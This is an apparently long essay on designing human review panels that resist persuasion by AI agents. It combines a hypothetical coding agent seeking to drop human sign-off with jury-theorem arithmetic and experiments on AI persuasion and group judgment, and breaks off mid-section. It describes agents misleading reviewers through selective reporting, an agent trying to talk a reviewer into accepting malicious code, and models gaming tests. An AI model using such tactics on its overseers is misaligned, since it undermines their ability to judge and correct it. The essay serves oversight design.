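# Designing human review panels that resist persuasion by AI systems

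## What a review panel does and how an AI could mislead it

A review panel is a group of people who approve, block or advise on decisions about an AI system, such as whether to release it, which tools it may use, and how closely a person has to watch it. Members mostly work from test results and reports that others have prepared. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists release and safeguards among the decisions that such tests inform, and adds that a claim about safety is only as sound as the test behind it. Some of the evidence comes from outside testers. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with these testers, while questions remain about the state of the science and the testers' independence.

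Suppose an AI developer has a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long software tasks on its own. For now, a person must sign off every change the agent makes to the company's main servers. The engineers would like to drop the sign-off, and a panel of five must approve or reject their request. The panel has a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The agent wrote a good part of it. The agent also built some of the tests, ran most of them, chose which results to report and drafted the summary, and it will answer the panel's questions. The panel could err by granting the permissions to an agent that should not have them (a false approval) or by withholding them from an agent that would have used them safely (a false rejection).

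The example is invented, but it resembles a real case. While testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff were short of time and used the model itself to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the technical report it published with the model. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's acknowledgement that a misaligned model could affect the measurement of its own abilities in this way, and criticizes Anthropic for then largely setting the worry aside.

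Some of this overlap is deliberate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that the developer write the safety case, because the developer takes responsibility for the release. It also recommends that outside review be part of the assurance process. So the panel will usually hear first from an interested party, meaning anyone, such as a company or a lobbyist, who gains from approval and supplies evidence or argument to the panel. In the example, the agent is also an interested party. Whether or not it gains anything in the ordinary sense, it counts as one because its training has left it inclined to push for approval.

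### Sound argument, misleading argument and over-trust

An agent can seek a panel's approval without doing anything wrong. Strategic persuasion is communication chosen to obtain a particular decision, whether or not it leaves the listener better informed, and an agent with a good case can do this by telling the truth. If it points out a test that the members had overlooked, and the test holds up, they are better off for having listened. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) calls this rational persuasion. It offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Its experiments with 10,101 people found that an AI model could change beliefs and behaviour.

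An AI can mislead a panel without saying anything false. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) puts lies in the same class as arguments that are technically true but leave out a crucial consideration. Suppose the agent correctly reports that it passed all 400 of its tests but does not mention that none of them used the kind of server at issue. A panel member who reads only the summary cannot find this gap, however carefully they read. Similarly, in the paper's preliminary trials, which used AI judges instead of human ones, the judges were generally good at spotting slanted arguments on factual questions but failed when they could not see the source documents. The paper also counts an AI system's honest mistakes as misleading persuasion, since they can produce the same bad decision and are hard to tell apart from deliberate ones. A panel therefore does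 not have to settle what the agent intended before treating the file as possibly misleading.

Reviewers can also over-trust an AI system that makes no argument. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without properly weighing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then received an AI system's advice. The question was whether the percentage lay above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, experts switched from their first answer to the AI system's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all the assessments. Time pressure did not change how often experts made these harmful switches, but it made the resulting errors larger.

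How far this carries over to a panel is unclear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Much of the evidence of the bias came from people recruited online for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. This is encouraging because panel members are experts with something at stake, but few have probably had much practice at judging this kind of agent.

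The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A panel can counter over-trust by slowing members down and making them check. Writing down a view first is evidently not a complete remedy, since the experts in the tissue study had already formed their own estimates. A member who has reasoned carefully from a slanted file instead needs a more balanced file.

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records that in July 2026 an AI agent under test tried to persuade a human reviewer to approve its work, and that the reviewer refused. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report had already listed adverse influence on decision-making among the ways that heavily used models could raise the risk of later harm, though the company rated the overall risk as very low. Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to low, citing greater uncertainty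 after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a majority vote can do

The standard mathematical argument for using five people rather than one is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth.

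For five members, one adds up the chances that exactly five, four or three of them are right:

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.7, the terms are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837. Five people who are each right 70% of the time therefore reach the right majority decision about 84% of the time.

If the agent's file misleads the members so that each is right with probability 0.4, the same formula shows that the majority is right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than any one member alone. Adding members makes it worse still, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the members have, and here they tend towards the wrong answer.

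The fall from 0.7 to 0.4 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for people who oversee AI systems. The closest evidence is a survey by Levy and colleagues, who asked eight researchers how much a misaligned AI system would raise the chance of a bad decision about controlling AI, compared with an AI system that was not scheming. Their guesses averaged 20 to 30 percentage points but varied widely, so a 30-point drop is at the pessimistic end of that average. Levy and colleagues also note that a specious argument could put the reviewer on guard and make a bad decision less likely.

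### Errors that the members share

An agent would mislead the panel only some of the time. Suppose that in four cases out of five, which are ordinary, each member has a 0.7 probability of being right, and that in the fifth the file misleads everyone and the probability drops to 0.4. The members now have correlated error, meaning that they tend to be wrong together because they share a source, an argument or a bias.

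| Members | Right in ordinary cases | Right in misleading cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% | 80% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% | 80% |

The panel of five gets about 27 of every hundred decisions wrong, 13 of the 80 ordinary ones and 14 of the 20 misleading ones. As the panel grows, its errors on ordinary cases fall towards zero, but its errors on misleading cases rise towards 20. Accuracy rises to just under 82% at 31 members, then falls towards 80%, the share of cases in which the file is not misleading.

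In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) prove the general result for jurors who all read the same body of evidence, whereas each voter in Condorcet's model gets a separate signal from the world. They count a juror as competent if the juror is likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, but even an ideal observer goes wrong when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, its majority verdict converges on the ideal observer's, so its accuracy converges on the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In the published version, Dietrich and List (2004) extend this concern beyond courtrooms to many expert panels.

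Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but they do not solve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes with a common cause remain correlated even if the voters never meet. One can formally restore independence by holding every common cause fixed and asking how the votes vary given this particular file. But most members will be wrong on some files, so the assumption that each member is more likely to be right than wrong fails instead. Discussion is not a sure remedy either. Dietrich and List account for it by treating the deliberation as part of the shared evidence. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives a slightly more favorable result for voters who influence one another. Their majority need not approach certainty, but it is more likely to be right than a single voter as long as individuals lean towards the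 truth.

For a panel as small as five, though, the correlation lowers average accuracy only slightly. Five members who were each right 64% of the time, with wholly separate errors, would reach the right decision about 75% of the time, against 73% here. (With 101 members, the figures are over 99% and 80%.) The greater harm to a small panel is that its vote becomes less informative. If the errors were separate, a unanimous verdict from those five would be wrong about one time in nineteen. With the shared misleading file, it is wrong about one time in nine. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) explains that an observer cannot tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous panel of AI advisers is right or wrong, and its mathematics applies equally to people.

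An agent that favours approval has the most use for a misleading file when an honest one would lead the panel to block the proposal. If the misleading cases are mainly of this kind, the panel's errors in them are mainly false approvals, and the panel of five approves about 68% of the proposals it should have blocked.

### Four choices in building a panel

Judging by the arithmetic, a designer could intervene in several ways. One is to make members more independent, which depends on where their evidence comes from as well as on whether they know each other. For this purpose, five strangers who read one file from the agent are less independent than five colleagues who each ran a separate test. Another is rotation, which means replacing or reassigning reviewers after a fixed time or at random. Levy and colleagues include persuasion that builds up over weeks or months, and a member who has relied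 on the same agent for a year gives such persuasion more time to work. The designer must also choose a voting rule and an approval threshold, which is how sure a member must be that a proposal is safe before voting for it. Requiring unanimity, for example, would reduce false approvals but increase false rejections. Finally, the designer can separate roles by having different people gather the evidence, argue the case, judge it and make the final decision. In the example, the agent gathers the evidence and argues the case, and it also influences the judging by drafting the summary.

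There is little direct evidence on these choices. Levy and colleagues write that researchers have acknowledged that AI could persuade its overseers but have not yet studied this systematically. Their own experiments with human subjects are still to come. Older institutions have long been in a similar position. A drug committee hears from the company whose product it is judging, and an environmental auditor inspects a plant whose owner wants a clean report. These institutions have tried different rules, and researchers can sometimes compare the results.

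The analogy may fail in several ways. A drug company does not normally help committee members read its application, but people who decide about AI systems are likely to use AI systems for help, perhaps ones closely related to the system under review, which would add another shared source of error. A company that deceives a regulator also risks fines and damage to its reputation, and it is hard to say what would deter an AI agent in the same way. Researchers can count deaths or recoveries in a drug trial, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game the tests. Finally, all the percentages above are averages over many decisions, so they offer little reassurance if a single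 false approval causes irreversible damage.

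## Experiments on how well AI persuades individuals

The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 in a misled member's chance of being right was only an assumption. Experiments in which an AI system tries to change one person's mind, usually in a short text conversation, provide some evidence of how persuasive AI can be. The participants are mostly online volunteers or students, and they discuss public policy, charity or physics puzzles, so the results don't apply directly to a panel.

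### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered each experiment, meaning they filed their analysis plan before collecting any data.

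In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

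The human persuaders included 132 laypeople picked at random, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could research their issues in advance and earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters practised on live participants for about an hour and a half.

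The AI systems still persuaded people more than the humans did. Averaged over the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI moved people 13.9 points towards the position it was arguing for, compared with the control group. The debaters moved them about 6 points less. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved people 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them 5.9 points more than that. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. The AI systems' lead over those conversations was also 6 points, which suggests that the humans didn't lose because they tried to compete on facts.

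The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away pennies may be a poor guide to real donations. That seems right, and the objection is stronger for a panel member, who has much more than a pound at stake.

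Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people from Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This would do little to protect a panel that votes a week after reading its file unless most of the fading happens in the first few days, and the follow-up came too late to show whether it does. The fading may not happen that quickly. Linch cites an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

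### Holding an AI to human length and speed

The second experiment bears most directly on panel design. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also slowed some of the AI systems, aiming for messages of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own averages.

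| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Coached debaters still did worse than the unrestricted AI, but they could tie the restricted one. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available.

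The researchers' explanation is that longer and faster messages carry more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between human and AI persuaders. This evidence is correlational, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

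The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did (75% of the variation). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

When the coding agent asks to drop the human sign-off, speed probably matters less in a written safety case, which members can read over several days, than in a live session where the agent answers questions. Length matters in both. Since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, it would make sense to limit the agent to as many claims as the panel can check. If checking one claim takes ten minutes, 37 claims take about six hours and 12 take two. A member with a free afternoon could check all 12 but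 would have to take some of the 37 on trust. The limit would have to cover everything the agent submits, or the agent could spread the same material over many short messages.

Relying on such a limit has at least two problems. First, judging by the unrestricted AI's average, the restricted AI still shifted opinions by nearly ten points, so the limit only brings an AI down to the level of a very good human advocate. Second, the agent still chooses which facts to present. An agent allowed twelve claims will presumably choose the twelve that help it most, and a short summary could easily omit that none of the 400 tests used the right kind of server. I would therefore restrict the agent's summary and arguments but give the panel access to all the underlying test records and let it choose which to examine. Nobody has tried this with a panel yet.

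### Pushing back, and failing to

A panel member who doubts a claim will naturally ask the agent to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4 while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the model's replies.

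When a consultant questioned an answer, GPT-4 usually stood by it and added statistics. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered and promised more effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, which fits the finding about the number of claims. Unlike the AI systems in the policy experiments, GPT-4 had been asked to help with an analysis, not to persuade anyone.

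The study covers only one business exercise, and its conversation records cannot show that pushing caused the escalation, since the consultants may have pushed hardest where the model held most firmly to its answer. Walsh does not report how often consultants abandoned a correct judgment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 are probably those who challenged the model. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, and newer models may respond better to criticism or defend their answers more skilfully.

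*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. They may have seen little point in arguing, since people in pilot studies had rated AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance.

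Results for single written messages are mixed. Stanford University (2025) describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument if they thought an AI had written it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey of over 1,500 Americans in which the label made no difference. Readers can't argue with the writer of a single message, so neither result is a good test of Tomaino's explanation.

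So a member who argues with the agent may prompt it to argue more persuasively, while one who doesn't may be easier to persuade. It is probably better for members to keep their objections and check them without the agent. The consulting study recommends checking facts outside the chat and using a second AI system to criticize the first. In the coding example, a member who doubts the test results could write down the objection and have an engineer rerun a test instead of asking the agent why the results are sound.

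### Trust in an assistant that keeps being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which AI systems to believe. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct. The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

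The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment assigned this feedback at random and ended with a question the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average).

| Final question | Feedback | Switched after four correct answers from the AI | Switched after four wrong answers from the AI |
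|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference in the last row could easily be chance). Feedback made people warier, but unsure participants still followed the consistently wrong advisor 61% of the time (Jones and colleagues would expect about 40% from guessing), even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They were also right no more than half the time about whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

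Trust seems to start high and then fall if something disproves the advice. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Human advisors persuaded 50%.

Review panels seldom get feedback this clear. If a panel wrongly refuses to drop the sign-off, it never finds out that the agent would have behaved well without it. If the panel wrongly agrees, the harm may take months to appear and may have other causes too. A panel could create some feedback by asking the agent to summarize test runs whose results the members will see afterwards.

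That would help against an agent that is often wrong, but much less against one that is right whenever someone can check and wrong on the point that matters. In the first experiment, after giving four correct answers, the advisor persuaded 96% of unsure participants to accept a false one. Only 24 participants were unsure, but the result suggests that a good record on questions people can check is little reason to trust an advisor on other questions.

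Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability did better on the original questions but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Choosing panel members for this trait would be premature, however, because *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that the people AI systems swayed had a higher need for cognition.

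True answers were somewhat more persuasive than false ones, but mainly to people who already had a firm view. Jones and colleagues estimate that among participants who were 50% confident, a true answer was only about one percentage point more likely to persuade than a false one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. This supports letting panel members study independent evidence before they hear from the agent, so that their confidence is well founded. Confidence alone is a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

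These experiments also hint at how newer models respond to pushback. On the questions put to both models, GPT-4.5 gave up its position in 4.6% of the conversations where it argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 did not give way in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had told both models to hold their positions, so GPT-5 probably just follows that instruction more faithfully. This explanation offers little reassurance to a panel facing an agent that training has inclined to seek approval.

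The artificial setting probably made persuasion easier. Most participants were students with no reward for accuracy, they were not allowed to look anything up, and the conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. A panel member, by contrast, can spend a day on one claim and ask for the records.

### Whether the real world offers any comfort

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very little evidence of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections, although one would expect to see effects by now if AI systems can beat champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign sent chatbot messages to voters, 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five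 covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

The election result is weak evidence, because an advertisement differs from a conversation and many other things affect votes. The reply rate is more informative, since over 98% of those voters never replied and so gave the chatbot no chance to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more generally that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

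Linch weighs the laboratory results against the lack of visible effects and places current AI systems between an ordinary person and a typical professional in persuasiveness. This judgment covers persuasion broadly, including mass campaigns and long relationships, so it is compatible with AI systems winning short text debates. In the later article *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI systems could soon become much more persuasive than the best humans.

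Sceptics of AI persuasion rely heavily on the argument that people may not pay attention to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion studies people under "enforced exposure". That is a reason to doubt that the results apply to political campaigns, but they are more relevant to review panels, whose members must pay attention as part of their job.

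Tadepalli gives other reasons why persuasion is easy in the laboratory. The subjects probably don't hold their views very strongly, the AI can write at length, and people trust it by default. The first two reasons also apply to the panel. A member has probably never thought about whether this agent should change servers without a sign-off, and a safety case can run to hundreds of pages. The third is less likely to apply, because members know the agent is an interested party and it is their job to be suspicious.

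Linch reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's human users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated written arguments, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory once people are willing to engage with it.

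Real reviewers can also resist persuasion. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, a tactic known as social engineering. This appears to be the July incident in which the reviewer refused. We cannot infer from one refusal how often such attempts would succeed, particularly against a reviewer who is tired or has approved the agent's last fifty requests.

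None of these experiments tested specialists assessing a safety case. The consultants were professionals, but they judged invented clothing brands. The physics puzzles had factual answers that the researchers knew in advance, whereas people who assess a safety case may have no agreed way to find out who was right.

Another gap in the research is the effect of long contact with an AI system. The trust experiments fitted five short conversations into one session. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* followed people through repeated exposure and found that many stayed close to their original opinions, but a panel member may have no original opinion about an agent's server permissions. A member who works with the same agent every day might learn its weak points or stop checking it.

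Every participant in these experiments also made up their mind alone. On a panel, a colleague might notice a false claim that one member accepted, or might hear it from that member and believe it too.

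## Experiments on groups judging liars and misleading AI advisers

A panel can combine its members' judgments by having them vote, talk, or do both. Psychologists have compared these options mostly with human liars, whom people are poor at catching. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, people in past experiments correctly told true statements from false ones 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists did about as badly as everyone else. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) put accuracy at 61% for truths and 48% for lies, and suggest that people hesitate to call something a lie because a mistaken accusation can have serious consequences. Panel members should hesitate less, because their job is to doubt the file.

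### Talking compared with voting

In 2015, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago published four experiments in which people judged, alone or in groups of three, whether a speaker was lying. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that in the first experiment, individuals were right 53.6% of the time and groups 61.7%. Most of the gain came from detecting lies. Groups caught 63.9% of them and individuals 51.2%. The difference was smaller for true statements (about 59.5% against 56%, if half of the statements were true). Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* adds that another of the experiments used a British television show whose contestants compete for up to £100,000 by judging when the others are lying. Groups also did better in that experiment.

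Klein and Epley also pooled the answers of people who had never spoken to each other, three at a time. These artificial groups were right 54% of the time, hardly more often than one person. Majority voting adds little accuracy when individuals do barely better than chance. Under Condorcet's formula, if three people are each right with probability 0.536 and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 55% of the time.

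Talking can help even then. Suppose one of the three notices that the speaker's story contradicts itself. The other two could outvote that person, but if the group talks first, the person can point out the contradiction and the others can check it against what they remember. Klein and Epley concluded that the gain came from this exchange and not from groups becoming more suspicious in general.

*Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues) mentions two earlier studies of lie detection that found no advantage for groups. One tested pairs, and the other tested groups of three to six but used only two speakers, so its result may reflect something peculiar to those speakers.

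Hamlin and colleagues ran their own experiment with 250 people, who read 16 accounts of holidays and judged which were invented. Most participants then saw the verdicts and written reasons of between one and 13 other people and could revise their answers. Average accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 66.6%, and seeing 13 opinions helped no more than seeing one. A comparison group that reread a summary of each story without seeing any opinions improved less, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants could not reply to one another, which may be why the gain was so small. Circulating written comments among panel members is probably a weak substitute for a meeting.

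The advantage of talking over voting also disappears when individuals are good at the task, because a majority vote amplifies their accuracy. Jia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration, crowdsourcing, and misinformation*, asked Stanford students to judge social media posts, half of them false, either alone or in groups of three that had to agree on an answer. The groups spotted 89.5% of the false posts and individuals 82.1%, with almost no difference on true posts. Simulated groups, formed by taking the majority vote of three randomly chosen individuals, spotted 90% of the false posts. They also recognized 77% of the true ones, against 71% for the groups that talked, though this difference could be due to chance.

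*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) tested both situations in one experiment. 250 students voted in groups of five on whether statements about politics and general knowledge, including some claims by real politicians, were true. Some groups voted without any contact, while others could first chat by text for up to three minutes. Every member earned a dollar if the majority was right. A statement was classed as easy if more than 60% of participants had leaned toward the correct answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% had.

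| Statements | One member, no chat | Majority of five, no chat | One member, after chat | Majority of five, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chatting made individual members more accurate on every kind of statement. It made the majority's judgment more accurate on hard statements but less accurate on easy ones, where groups that chatted were right 83% of the time, compared with 92% for groups that didn't.

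In the groups that did not chat, each member was right 77% of the time and the majority was right 92% of the time, about what Condorcet's formula predicts for five independent voters. Chatting improved individual votes, but the majority was then only about as accurate as a single member, as one would expect if the five nearly always voted the same way.

Whether discussion helps a panel depends on how often its case files are misleading. Suppose, as assumed earlier, that four cases in five are ordinary and one is misleading, and that the panel does as well on these as Burdea and Woon's groups did on easy and hard statements, respectively. The panel is then right 78% of the time if it votes without discussion and 75% if it discusses first. On the misleading cases alone, however, discussion cuts the error rate from 78% to 56%. A panel that fears one false approval more than several false rejections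 should probably discuss cases before voting, despite the slightly lower overall accuracy.

The students each brought a little knowledge of their own, and the chat transcripts show them sharing related facts and raising doubts. Five people who have all read the same safety case and nothing else would have less to tell each other, so the comparison makes discussion look more useful than it would be for them.

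### Eight people who never met

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's wrong advice affects a group's majority vote. Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets looked down from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. An AI system marked the objects red or blue to show its own assessment, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers had told participants that the AI was imperfect and that they should decide for themselves. In poor light, the majority vote of eight people was right 99% of the time when the AI was right, but only 42.6% of the time when it was wrong.

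Baker and colleagues tested each participant alone and then calculated how each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight would have voted. The result therefore concerns voting and is not evidence that discussion fails. Individuals averaged 84% accuracy over all the trials in poor light but only 43.5% on those where the AI was wrong, so the majority was hardly worse than one person. Most of the errors arose because the false markers misled people individually, which adding more votes could not correct.

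The experiment measured a fall in accuracy from well above one half to about 0.4, the kind of fall that was only assumed in the jury arithmetic. But spotting shapes in the dark within seconds is very different from reading a safety case, so the size of the fall may not be the same for review panels.

The best performer in a typical set of eight was right about 83% of the time even when the AI was wrong, but a majority vote gives that person only one of eight votes. Baker and colleagues tried giving more weight to members who were more confident, which raised accuracy to only 54.4% because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. A discussion might have done better if the person who resisted the false marker could have pointed to something on the screen that the others had missed. On a review panel, the equivalent is a member who can open the test records and show that all 400 tests used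 the wrong kind of server.

### Advice from several AI systems at once

A panel may also consult several AI systems of its own to see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how people respond to such agreement. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 260 of them took part in the comparison of different numbers of AI advisers. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read the predictions and explanations of one, three or five advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, a little better than the participants' own 64%.

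Three advisers led to more accurate final answers than one on the income and dating tasks (about 74% against 71%, and 68% against 64%). Five did no better than three. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task.

Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. Here are the results for people with three advisers, counting only the cases where the participant had at first disagreed with the majority of them:

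| Task | Advisers | Switched when the majority was right | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 65% |

When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer about someone's income, only about one in five participants who had been right kept their answer. When one adviser dissented, three in five did. But the dissent also made people more reluctant to accept corrections they needed, which offset this benefit. Their accuracy in these disagreements was slightly lower, probably in part because cases that split the advisers were harder.

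A lone dissenter therefore makes people more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This can still help a panel when the AI advisers are urging approval, because stubbornness leads to fewer false approvals, though also to more false rejections. That trade is reasonable when the harm from a false approval would be hard to undo. Too much disagreement seems unhelpful, however. With five advisers, participants' accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split.

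Some participants said they went along with the advisers because of social pressure, while others treated agreement as evidence. One explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." That inference is sound only if the advisers could have reached different answers for different reasons. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose varied advisers. A panel that consults five copies of one model, or five models that have all read the agent's summary, would see much more agreement, but that agreement would be much weaker evidence. The panel should count such advisers as a single source. For a second opinion, it should use a different model and give it the underlying records instead of the summary.

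### How a discussion can spread an error

Group polarisation is the tendency of a discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. One long-standing explanation is that members give each other new arguments for the side most of them already favour. If most lean towards approval, most of the points they raise will support it, and each member will hear some new ones. Everyone becomes surer, even if nobody is trying to please anyone else.

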